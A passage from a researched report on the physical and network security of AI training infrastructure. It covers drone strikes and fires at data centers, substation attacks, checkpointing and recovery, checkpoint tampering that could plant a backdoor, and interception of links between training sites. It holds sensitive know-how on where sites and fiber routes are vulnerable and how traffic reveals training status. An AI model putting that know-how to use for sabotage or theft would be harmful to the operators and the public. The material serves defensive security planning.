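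A fire, a burst pipe or a substation failure can still disable one of these zones without affecting the others, even when they are this close together. But Iran's drones can fly much farther than 100 km, so a force that can reach one zone can probably reach all of them. Site security would not have stopped the drones either because, as Chan notes, the guards, fences, cameras and alarms are there to keep out intruders. The strikes were thus a common-cause failure, as in the earlier seven-cable calculation. AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

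Spare capacity would have been a problem even if every customer's software had switched zones perfectly. Suppose three equal zones each run at two-thirds of their capacity. If one fails, the other two can just carry the full load. If two fail, the last zone can carry only half of it:

1 ÷ (3 × 2/3) = 0.5

To survive the loss of two of three zones, customers could run each zone at only one-third of capacity. They would then pay for three times as much computing as they use, instead of the one and a half times needed to survive the loss of one zone.

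Before the war, most customers had decided against paying for a second region. Commenting on an earlier AWS outage, Uptime Institute (2025) said it was reasonable to expect whole regions to fail rarely, but warned that averages can mislead. The estimate was sound for the failures operators had seen until then, none of which were caused by war.

Other customers could not legally use a second region. Banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country to protect its confidentiality. Christian argues that these rules forced some of them to wait out the failure, and that governments may eventually have to allow backups abroad. The rules may also have contributed to permanent data loss.

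The damaged facilities were general cloud sites, and no public evidence shows that anyone was training a frontier model there. The closest known link to frontier AI is that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. The military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Iran has also threatened the Stargate UAE campus, but the campus was not yet running and OpenAI had not signed a lease there by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

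The strikes are strong evidence that drones can disable large data center buildings for months, but weaker evidence of how much harm a strike on a training campus would do. The owner of a training campus can protect the weights by keeping a copy elsewhere, as most AWS customers did with their data. But the owner may have no second site with enough chips to continue the run, while a bank needs only a small part of another cloud region.

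### Fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

Two fires in peacetime did comparable damage without an attacker.

On March 10, 2021, a fire destroyed SBG2, a five-story data center in Strasbourg belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud, and burned part of the data center next door. Two more data centers on the same campus were undamaged but had to shut down, so a customer with servers in all four lost service at all of them. The internet monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that 3.6 million websites went offline.

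Firefighters found two UPS units burning, but investigators did not establish the cause for certain. The building had no automatic extinguishing system and no single switch to shut off the electricity, and cutting the power took about three hours. In the Emirates, firefighters cut the power quickly, which ended service at once but made the fire safer to fight. A site needs a single shutoff switch, and whoever controls it can stop all the work there.

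Some customers with data at OVHcloud's Strasbourg campus lost it permanently because their backups were on the same campus. One had paid for a backup that OVHcloud kept in the building that burned, and in 2023 a French court ordered OVHcloud to pay compensation.

The second fire began on September 26, 2025, at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. Workers were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries when one caught fire. The fire lasted about 22 hours and destroyed 384 batteries. It directly damaged 96 government computer systems, and officials shut down another 551 because the cooling had failed, so 647 went offline. A later count raised the total to 709. The government needed about three months to restore them all.

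The worst loss was G-Drive, an online storage service that about 125,000 officials used for their work files. Its 858 terabytes had no outside backup, and officials explained that the system was too large for one. That is a weak excuse by the standards of AI companies. It equals about 31 full checkpoints of the illustrative 2-trillion-weight model:

858 ÷ 28 ≈ 31

The Daejeon fire, and probably the Strasbourg one, began in equipment meant to keep the servers running. More batteries make a site less dependent on the grid but add fuel for a fire. Operators can reduce that risk by putting the batteries in separate buildings or behind fire-resistant walls. Daejeon's batteries were in the same room as servers until workers began moving them.

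### Metcalf and Northern Virginia

An attacker can also stop a data center without approaching it, by damaging the grid. Early on April 16, 2013, unknown gunmen attacked the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, which supplies power to Silicon Valley. They cut nearby telephone cables and then damaged 17 transformers in about 20 minutes. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity and asking other power plants to produce more. The damage cost about $15 million, and the substation was working again after 27 days, but no one has been charged with the attack.

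At Metcalf, a few people with ordinary weapons disabled an important substation and escaped, which suggests that such attacks require few resources. But the grid could route power around the substation, and crews could repair the transformers instead of ordering new ones. The same attack might have had much worse results for a campus that depended on a single substation and had to wait two and a half years for replacement transformers.

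On July 10, 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously, removing 1,500 MW of demand, although there was no attack or serious damage. According to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, failed equipment on a 230-kilovolt line caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. The data centers' protection systems responded by switching to batteries and generators. Some of these systems count disturbances and, after several in a short time, keep the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

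The data centers' own equipment worked and users noticed little, but the grid was at risk. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, so a sudden loss of demand raises voltage and frequency. If they rise too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage. Operators kept voltage and frequency under control that evening by adjusting equipment on the network. The danger arose because dozens of data centers protected themselves at once, in a way that was sensible for a single site.

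A single campus may soon be able to cause a drop in demand as large as the one in Virginia. The estimated IT power of Colossus 2, 1,246 MW, is already 83 percent of the demand lost there. Grid operators therefore want large data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. This would make the grid more stable but expose the sites' equipment to poorer-quality power.

### Gladstone AI's warning

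In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the company, warned that none of the leading AI data centers was secure against theft or sabotage by a capable state. Their most widely quoted claim was that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

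The argument is that a site depends on a few components that are exposed and hard to replace, and that Chinese companies make many of them. Because these companies already have long order backlogs, China could prolong repairs by delaying replacements if it wanted to slow American AI development.

Gladstone relied mainly on interviews with data center builders and former intelligence and special forces personnel, many of them anonymous, and on a visit to a large company's data center with a former special forces member. People with that experience are well placed to notice weaknesses. But Gladstone understandably redacted the details of the $20,000 attack, so outsiders can't check whether the cost is realistic or whether the site had spare parts. The claim was also an expert judgment about an attack that had not happened.

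The 2026 strikes confirm that an attack can close a large data center for more than six months. They also support the claim that the weapons can be cheap compared with the target, since an Iranian attack drone is commonly estimated to cost $20,000 to $50,000. But that price leaves out any drones that air defenses shot down, as well as the missile and drone forces that Iran had spent decades building. A small group operating secretly inside the United States would not have Iran's arsenal or the chance to keep striking for months.

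The length of the Gulf outages is also an imperfect test of Gladstone's argument, because Iran damaged several buildings and the fighting made repairs dangerous. No public account attributes the length of the outages to a shortage of Chinese parts, so the second step of the argument remains untested. The peacetime cases suggest that a six-month outage is possible but far from certain. Metcalf's transformers took 27 days to repair, and South Korea restored its government's systems in about three months, partly by moving some of them to other facilities.

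Gladstone's estimate is most plausible for a site where one attack destroys a component that has no spare or substitute, and less plausible as a general figure for AI data centers. Owners know which of their components can't be readily replaced, but they have good security reasons not to publish the list.

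## What an interruption costs a training run

A training run resumes from its latest checkpoint, so an interruption loses the work done since then, plus the time it takes to get enough chips running again. The total time lost is usually less than an hour for a failed chip but can be months for a destroyed building, and checkpoints can prevent only part of that longer loss.

### Saving and resuming

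Each chip holds only part of the training state, so a checkpoint consists of many pieces that must all come from the same step. The checkpoint also records the run's position in the training data. The simplest method pauses training while the chips write the checkpoint to storage. Newer systems quickly copy the state into CPU memory, and a separate program writes it to storage while training continues.

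Reflection AI used this method for Beam, a model with 501.3 billion weights. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a full checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes and the run saved one every 250 steps. That is about 15 bytes per weight, close to the 14 in the earlier example of a 2-trillion-weight model.

When a chip fails, the software has to detect the failure, stop the other chips, bring in a spare machine, reconnect everything, load the checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. In Beam's main training run, the median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. The chips then ran slowly for a while, and a typical restart took about an hour in total. In 19 cases the run crashed again before returning to normal speed.

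### How often to save

Saving a training run's progress more often takes more time but reduces the work lost when something fails. The standard compromise is the Young–Daly rule, which Young published in 1974 and Daly later refined.

Let C be the time a save takes, T the time between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Saving uses up a share C/T of the run. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, T/2, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this is true whatever statistical pattern the failures follow. With one failure per period M, the total share of time lost is:

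C/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2 × C × M)

At this interval the two terms are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out, and they add up to √(2C/M). The formula leaves out restart time. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version that includes it, and the best interval hardly changes as long as the time between failures is much longer than the time a restart takes.

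Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on 16,384 chips, provides a historical example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 percent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The mean time between failures was:

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes

If each save stopped the chips for one minute, the best interval and the share of time lost would be:

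T = √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes

√(2 × 1 ÷ 186) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percent

The one-minute save time is an assumption. Meta reported that over 90 percent of the time went to useful training even with restarts, so its saves probably paused the chips for less than a minute. A two-second pause would reduce the best interval between saves to about 3.5 minutes and the lost time to about 2 percent.

ByteDance saves even more often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checkpoints after every step and keeps backups in the memory of other machines, with less than 0.9 percent overhead. In a test on 64 chips in *Leto* (2026), recovery from memory took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds to repeat lost work. But copies in memory disappear when the power fails, so a run still needs slower copies in storage.

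### Measurements from larger and newer runs

Adding chips makes failures more frequent. If chips fail independently, the mean time between failures for the whole run is the mean time for one chip divided by the number of chips. At Llama 3's per-chip failure rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes.

Meta's own estimate for that size is worse, at one failure every 18 minutes (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). A conventional restart at that scale takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training.

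Their solution is to divide the chips into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out for repairs and the others continue. In a test with 12 groups and about 98,000 chips, losing and restoring one group stopped the whole run for about 3 minutes. Each 18-minute cycle would then have 8 minutes at full capacity and 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 groups:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.80, or 80 percent

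This figure is a projection from one short test, not a measurement of a long run.

The table compares it with measured runs, including Google's Gemini 2.5, whose figure comes from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). The companies define useful training time in slightly different ways.

| Run | Chips | Useful training time | Source |
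|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 in multiple data centers | 93% | Jouppi and colleagues |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, projection with groups | About 98,000 | 80% | Salpekar and colleagues |
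| Beam | 6,144 | 77% overall, 92% in the last 3.4 days | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Beam used the fewest chips and had the worst result of the measured runs, so size is not the only factor. The run recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days. Its chips were also used for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, about a third of the lost time. Fixes to the software and to the detection of faulty hardware helped raise the figure to 92 percent by the end.

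These runs already recover from failures that happen every few hours or more often, so destroying a single server would achieve almost nothing. To cause serious delay, an attacker would have to disable more machines than the operator has spares for, or keep causing failures faster than the run can recover.

### A failed chip, a lost link, a power cut and a destroyed site

| Event | Work lost | What determines the delay |
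|---|---|---|
| Failed chip | Seconds to perhaps half an hour | Time to bring in a spare and restart |
| Lost inter-site link | Usually little | Whether each site can train alone, and how long the repair takes |
| Power cut | Everything since the last checkpoint in storage | Length of the outage, plus the restart |
| Destroyed site | Everything since the last off-site checkpoint | How soon the company can replace the missing chips |

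If a company splits one copy of the model between two sites, losing the link stops the run, because neither site has all the weights. If each site has a complete copy, both can keep training. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips train independently and a central program merges their results without waiting for missing groups. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, using 16 groups raised the share of computing that was useful from 40 to 86 percent. The simulation models chip failures, so it is weaker evidence about whether two sites could merge their work after training separately for a week.

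A power cut stops every chip at the site. The *Beam* run had several power failures that made all its machines unusable. Meta's system for 100,000 chips writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart and an interruption loses about 17 minutes of work on average. A six-hour power cut would therefore set a run back by six hours, plus 17 minutes of repeated work and the time to restart. More frequent checkpoints would barely reduce that delay. They also wouldn't help much after a one-second power failure at a site without batteries for its chips, because most of the delay would come from the restart.

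The destruction of a site is different because the chips don't come back. Suppose a company trains a model at two equal sites and loses one of them halfway through a 90-day run. A current checkpoint survives at the other site. The remaining 45 days of work will take:

45 ÷ 0.5 = 90 days

The model is 45 days late. If the surviving checkpoint is a day old, the company also has to repeat a day's work at half speed, which adds two days. If no checkpoint survives, repeating all 90 days of work at half speed takes 180 days and makes the model 135 days late. In this example, the checkpoint prevents 90 days of delay but cannot prevent the other 45.

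Replacement chips can shorten the delay. If the company restores full capacity after 30 days, it will have done 15 days' worth of full-capacity work and have 30 days' worth left, so the run will finish after 60 days, only 15 days late. Those chips would probably have to come from inference or other projects, because the slowed run would finish long before a damaged site reopened. The Gulf data centers stayed closed for over six months after the strikes.

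Real runs may not slow down in exact proportion to the number of chips lost. If too few chips remain, the model no longer fits in their memory. A company with all its training chips at one campus could not train after losing that campus until it found capacity elsewhere.

### Every backup is another copy to steal

A thief with a backup checkpoint can run the model, but widely used security standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints or their integrity, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The foundation recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as an organization's most privileged systems.

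An off-site backup also has to leave the site somehow. The training state of the illustrative model is 28 terabytes, or 224 trillion bits. Sending it takes:

At 10 gigabits per second: 22,400 seconds, or about 6 hours

At 10 megabits per second: 22.4 million seconds, or about 259 days

At the higher speed, a company could send several backups a day. At the lower speed, which a site might impose to stop thieves, the run would probably end before the first backup arrived. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions such limits as an option for high-security sites. A site with a tight limit would have to send its backups on encrypted drives.

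Weekly courier deliveries seem better than daily ones unless the company expects an attack on the building. If a drive leaves once a week and takes a day to arrive, the newest copy in safe storage is between one and eight days old, or 4.5 on average. In the example with half the chips lost, that adds nine days to the 45-day delay. Daily deliveries would add only three days, but they would give a thief seven times as many shipments to intercept.

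A stolen drive is useless without the key if the backup is encrypted, so the key becomes a target for theft. The company has to keep a copy of the key outside the site, or a fire could destroy the only means of reading the backup. A typical key is only 32 bytes, too small for any limit on outbound data to keep it from leaking. The company could divide the key among several people, or keep it in tamper-resistant devices that use it without revealing it.

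An incomplete backup is also useless. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, describes training on a rented machine with eight chips while a second machine copied the newest 33-gigabyte checkpoint about every two hours. The second machine kept each copy only after another pass found nothing left to transfer. A frontier developer should also test whether a run can resume from the drives it has stored.

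### Why a wrong checkpoint can be worse than a lost one

The time lost to an outage stops growing once the run resumes. But an altered checkpoint may load normally, and all later training builds on it. If the company discovers the change after 30 days, it may have to discard those 30 days of training, 120 times as much as it would lose in a six-hour power cut. If nobody discovers it, the company may release a model with a backdoor.

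Faulty chips can cause similar damage without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result but reports no error. Google's *Gemini* (2023) report estimated that this would affect its largest training run every week or two. Wan and colleagues explain that one machine's error can spread to the whole model because the chips combine their results at every step.

Such errors can be hard to trace. In Meta's recurring job on 32,000 chips, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. A skilled attacker would presumably make a change that is much harder to notice.

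The usual warning sign is a sudden rise in the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error during training. But the most harmful errors don't always cause such a rise. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced errors into two small models with about 130 million weights each. In the part of training where the model makes its predictions, the most lasting damage came from errors in the calculations that determine which other words the model pays attention to. These errors had only a modest immediate effect on the loss, while errors in several other calculations in that part of training caused larger jumps that faded.

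Xia and colleagues' protection system does the vulnerable calculations twice and compares the results. This and the system's other checks added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that instead looks for abnormal changes to the weights and repeats the latest step when it finds one. Both methods worked well, but the largest model in either study had only about 1.3 billion weights.

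### Hashes, signatures and repeated computation

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so comparing hashes before loading a checkpoint reveals damage or tampering in storage or in transit. An attacker who can replace the file might also replace the hash. A digital signature prevents this, because nobody can sign the new hash without the site's secret key.

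Neither protects against errors that happen before the site signs the checkpoint. If a faulty chip or an intruder in the training software has already changed the weights, the signature will still be valid.

Repeating the computation can catch some of these errors. The operator starts from an earlier checkpoint, runs the same steps with the same data on different machines and compares the results bit by bit. The machines should be different because a defective chip may make the same mistake twice. The comparison works only if the software produces identical results every time, and Meta had to turn off some speed optimizations to achieve that in its tests of individual servers.

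ByteDance has an efficient way to find the faulty machine. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The operator divides them into six groups of four and reruns a small version of the job on each group. The error appears in the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15. The operator then regroups the machines and repeats the test, and the error appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 was in both groups. The method works only if the error recurs during the tests, and an intermittent fault may not cause it again.

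Repeating an entire run would double its cost, but a company could check random samples. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the company repeats ten of them, for about 1 percent more computing. If an attacker has tampered with 100 intervals, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent

If the attacker needs to change only one interval, the chance is 1 percent. Repetition also can't detect poisoned training data or malicious code if the second run uses the same data and code.

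Recovery requires a checkpoint from before the change. Saxena and colleagues show that the usual rule for checkpoint intervals fails when errors take very long to detect. A company that keeps only recent checkpoints may find the error in all of them, so it needs to keep some old ones, perhaps one for each week of the run. Each gives a thief another copy of the partly trained model to target. These copies can stay on site, because tampering doesn't destroy the building, but they should be in storage that the training software cannot overwrite.

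## Interception of the links between training sites

A company that trains one model at several sites has to send gradients (calculations of how each weight should change) over many miles of fiber outside its property. Sometimes it sends the weights too. A spy who can read that traffic may be able to copy the model without entering a building or interrupting the training run.

### Why companies connect their campuses

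Electricity is the main reason to split a training run. In the United States, requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Several smaller sites in different regions can be easier to supply than one huge campus. Cooling also sets a limit. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes work by Google, Cisco and Marvell on networks that join data centers across regions.

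Connecting training sites with fiber costs far less than building them. In a hypothetical 10 GW training run that Epoch AI designed across 23 sites, the 4,800 km fiber network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Patel and colleagues point out that most of the cost of a land route is for permits and digging, so 1,000 fiber pairs cost only slightly more than 200. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can find enough power for one, because every link adds complexity and another way for the run to fail.

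Microsoft's Fairwater network, the best-known example, connects a campus in Wisconsin with one in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles and five states away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance to the availability of land and power. The sites communicate over 120,000 miles of fiber that Microsoft reserves for AI work. Some of this fiber is new and some was bought years earlier, and its deployment increased the total length of Microsoft's network by over 25 percent in a year. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes all 120,000 as new "fiber miles". That unit normally counts each strand separately, so a 120-mile cable with 1,000 strands would reach the total. The figure therefore measures the network's capacity rather than the length of the route that someone would have to guard.

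In a 2025 speech quoted in *Multicluster training*, Microsoft's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, put the network's bandwidth at up to 400 terabits per second. By July 2026 the Wisconsin campus was operating with 369 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Microsoft its likely users. Microsoft's two announcements describe the network's capabilities but do not name a model that was trained at both sites.

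Other companies have similar systems. Google Cloud advertises a network that can join more than a million of its own AI chips (TPUs) at multiple sites into one training cluster. WhiteFiber Continuum, a smaller system, connects two sites over 83 km of fiber at 136 terabits per second, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), advertising from WEKA, one of its suppliers. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

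### How much data crosses the link

In the simplest method, each site has a complete copy of the weights and processes its own share of every batch. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and make the same changes to their copies. For the illustrative model with 2 trillion weights, gradients of 2 bytes each come to 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange gradients after each one, the link has to carry, in each direction:

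32 terabits ÷ 10 seconds = 3.2 terabits per second

This assumes that the chips can keep computing during the transfer. If they have to wait, the exchange must be much faster. In its 10 GW example, Epoch AI allows the exchange to take at most 5 percent as long as the computation, which here means half a second:

32 terabits ÷ 0.5 seconds = 64 terabits per second

Either rate would fit within the 400 terabits per second that Guthrie described. A company can also exchange updates less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, the average falls to:

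32 terabits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 0.0064 terabits, or 6.4 gigabits, per second

An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry that.

### DiLoCo and its cost in quality

Copies of a model drift apart if they train separately for too long. The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google researchers introduced in 2023. All sites start with the same weights, and each trains alone on different data for a set number of steps. Each site then subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. For M sites, the average difference for each weight is:

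Δ = (sum over all sites of starting weight − new weight) ÷ M

A second optimization step uses Δ to update the starting weights, and every site continues training from the result. This step also uses earlier updates, which works much better than simply averaging the sites' weights.

The original method sends everything at once, so the link is idle most of the time and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* use 24 fragments and exchange one at each step, so all the fragments cross the link every 24 steps.

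The table applies these schedules to the illustrative model, with 10-second steps and 2 bytes per value.

| Exchange | Average rate in each direction | Data in each direction over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, every step | 3.2 terabits per second | 3.1 million terabytes |
| One of 24 fragments, every step | 133 gigabits per second | 130,000 terabytes |
| Everything, every 500 steps | 6.4 gigabits per second | 6,200 terabytes |

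The loss of quality has been small in tests so far. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports average benchmark accuracy of 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Looser coordination can still harm training. In one of Google's tests, groups of chips ran at different speeds, and the central program merged results as soon as any one group was ready. The average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. Having the program wait briefly for more groups brought the score back to 37.0 percent. A failed exchange can also make training unstable, because differences between the copies of the model are no longer corrected. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) proposes approximate exchanges that keep those differences small without requiring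 an exact match across all sites.

The illustrative model is about 170 times as large as Google's 12-billion-weight model, so these results do not show that the method works equally well at the frontier, though in Google's tests it compared better with conventional training as models grew. Low-communication methods also let volunteers train models together over the ordinary internet. Such projects are growing about 20-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, they are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. The links worth tapping therefore belong to large companies for now.

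### What an interceptor could learn

Complete weights are the most valuable data on an unencrypted link. A company sends them when it delivers a finished model, sets up a new site, restores a site after a long failure or stores a backup elsewhere. In Decoupled DiLoCo, groups of chips send pieces of their weights to the central program throughout the run and receive updated pieces back. If the program is at another site, all 24 pieces of the illustrative model would cross the link every four minutes. The pieces would come from slightly different training steps, but late in a run that would probably make little difference to a copy assembled from them.

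Gradients are less useful to an interceptor who doesn't know the weights' starting values. Suppose the interceptor works out from the gradients that a weight fell by 0.02 and then rose by 0.01. They know it fell by 0.01 overall, but they can't tell that it is now 0.49 unless they know it started at 0.50. Someone who had an old checkpoint, a complete recording of later gradients and the training software's settings could reconstruct the current weights, which is one more reason to guard old checkpoints.

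Gradients can also reveal training data. Researchers have reconstructed images and short texts from the gradients of small models. Frontier developers average gradients over millions of tokens, which makes reconstruction much harder.

Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its volume or timing. Regular bursts reveal how long each training step takes. The size of a burst suggests the size of the model, although 4 terabytes could mean 2 trillion weights at 2 bytes each or 4 trillion at 1 byte. A long gap in traffic suggests a failure, which could help a saboteur judge whether an attack worked. A company can hide these patterns by filling the link with dummy data at a constant rate. This adds little expense on private fiber, because the capacity would otherwise be unused.

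In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker gets between two sites and poses as each to the other. They can then read and change the data, and altered gradients could corrupt the model at every site. Guo and Tomlinson warned of this in a July 2026 draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writing that connecting data centers exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can target connections and intercept traffic. Their example of multi-site training is Microsoft's network. Dedicated fiber is less exposed than the public internet, but it still crosses land that the company doesn't control. The draft recommends general protections, such as checking every user and device, but none specific to these links.

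### From Ivy Bells to the 2013 disclosures

In the early 1970s, the United States began tapping a Soviet naval cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, in an operation called Ivy Bells. Divers from a submarine attached a recorder that picked up signals through the cable's covering, and submarines returned regularly to collect the tapes. Much of the traffic was unencrypted, apparently because the Soviet Navy thought nobody could reach the cable. The operation ended after Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee, sold the secret to the Soviet Union in 1980.

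In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about much larger programs that did not need submarines. In one, Tempora, the British agency GCHQ copied traffic from fiber-optic cables that land in Britain. It stored the content for about three days and records of who had contacted whom for about 30. In the NSA's Upstream program, American telecom companies gave the agency access to traffic on their networks.

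The closest precedent for spying on a training run is MUSCULAR, a program in which the NSA and GCHQ copied data moving between Google's data centers, and between Yahoo's, outside the United States. They did this even though both companies owned the fiber or leased it for their own use. At the time, Google encrypted its users' connections but had not finished encrypting the links between its data centers. It sped up that work after the program was disclosed, and Yahoo encrypted its links in 2014.

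### Easier places to listen than the seabed

A modern undersea cable is much harder to tap than the one in the Sea of Okhotsk. Optical fiber leaks almost no signal, so a spy has to reach the glass inside a cable that also carries thousands of volts, without causing a fault that the operator would notice. Then the spy has to get the data home. At 3.2 terabits per second, one day of traffic in one direction comes to:

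3.2 ÷ 8 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 35,000 terabytes

A recorder that a submarine visits once a month could not hold all of the traffic. It would have to select a small part or send the data away over another cable.

A landing station has electricity, indoor access to the fibers, and other connections that can carry copies of the traffic. A government can also order the owner to cooperate. On land, fiber usually follows roads, railways and power lines, with an amplifier every 60 to 100 km. A 700-mile (1,130 km) route would need about 11 to 18 amplifiers even if it were straight. Many amplifiers are in small, unstaffed huts, where someone who looks like a technician might not attract attention.

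An intruder in another country who controls a company's routers can copy its traffic without physical access to the route. In 2024 American officials announced that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine US telecom companies. A company that owns its fiber and equipment doesn't depend on a carrier's security, but its own network becomes the target. Backup routes need protection too. After Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in 1914, Germany sent the Zimmermann telegram over an American diplomatic line that ran through Britain, and British intelligence intercepted it.

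### Encryptors, keys and conduit

With link encryption, a device at each end scrambles everything that leaves the site and adds a short code to each piece of data so that the receiver can detect changes. The usual cipher, AES-256, has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one.

Microsoft's two announcements discuss the speed of the Fairwater network but not its encryption. The company's general policy is to use network hardware to encrypt Azure traffic between data centers, and this presumably covers Fairwater.

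Faster links need more encryptors. If one encryptor handles 400 gigabits per second, each end of the 3.2-terabit link needs eight, and each end of the 64-terabit link needs 160. A single slower device is enough for 6.4 gigabits per second. Low-communication training therefore makes it easier to use a few thoroughly tested encryptors, but it does not make the data less sensitive.

An attacker is more likely to steal a key than to guess it. The encryptors have to generate keys unpredictably, change them regularly and store them where ordinary software cannot read them. They also have to verify each other's identity, or a man in the middle could agree on a separate key with each site. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the March draft of a standard for the highest RAND security level, requires encryptors with cryptographic modules that meet at least Level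 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Level 3 includes protection against physical tampering, but the draft leaves open whether it is enough. The NSA certifies stronger devices, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

It also requires at least two encryptors in series at each connection, from different suppliers. The data passes through both, so a flaw in one product does not expose it. The benefit depends on how independent the products are. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of defeating each one. If the two chances are independent, the chance of defeating both is:

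0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

But if both products contain the same chip, and there is a 2 percent chance that the attacker has compromised it, the total rises to:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.022, or about 1 in 45

Buyers therefore need to know who made the components as well as which company's brand is on the device. The two devices should also have separate keys and, ideally, separate administrators.

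The second encryptor protects the data but makes the link less reliable. A secure encryptor is "fail-closed", meaning it blocks all traffic if it breaks. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time, encryptor failures take down a link with one at each end for about 17 hours a year, and a link with two at each end for about 35. Sites with complete copies of the model could train through most of these interruptions. Spare encryptors would help too, but Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to arrange them securely.

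Alarmed conduit, a strong pipe with sensors that detect tampering, adds physical protection. American rules for classified facilities require such protection only for unencrypted traffic. The draft SL5 standard also requires it for encrypted traffic from the machines that hold the weights, including traffic between nearby buildings. This is practical on a campus, where guards can respond to an alarm within minutes. It would be much harder across a 700-mile link, even with sensors along the whole route.

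### Recording now and decrypting later

An interceptor who cannot read encrypted traffic today may record it and try to decrypt it later. The weak point is usually how the two ends agree on a key. Older key-agreement methods rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, which would reveal the keys to the recorded traffic. The AES-256 cipher itself should remain secure.

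In 2024, NIST published ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method of key exchange. A cautious company can combine it with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both, or the company can deliver secret keys in person. It has to take either step before sending the data, because new keys cannot protect already recorded traffic.

The cost of recording depends on how often the sites exchange updates. If storage costs $15 per terabyte, recording one direction of the illustrative 90-day run would cost:

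Exchange every step: 3.1 million terabytes × $15 ≈ $47 million

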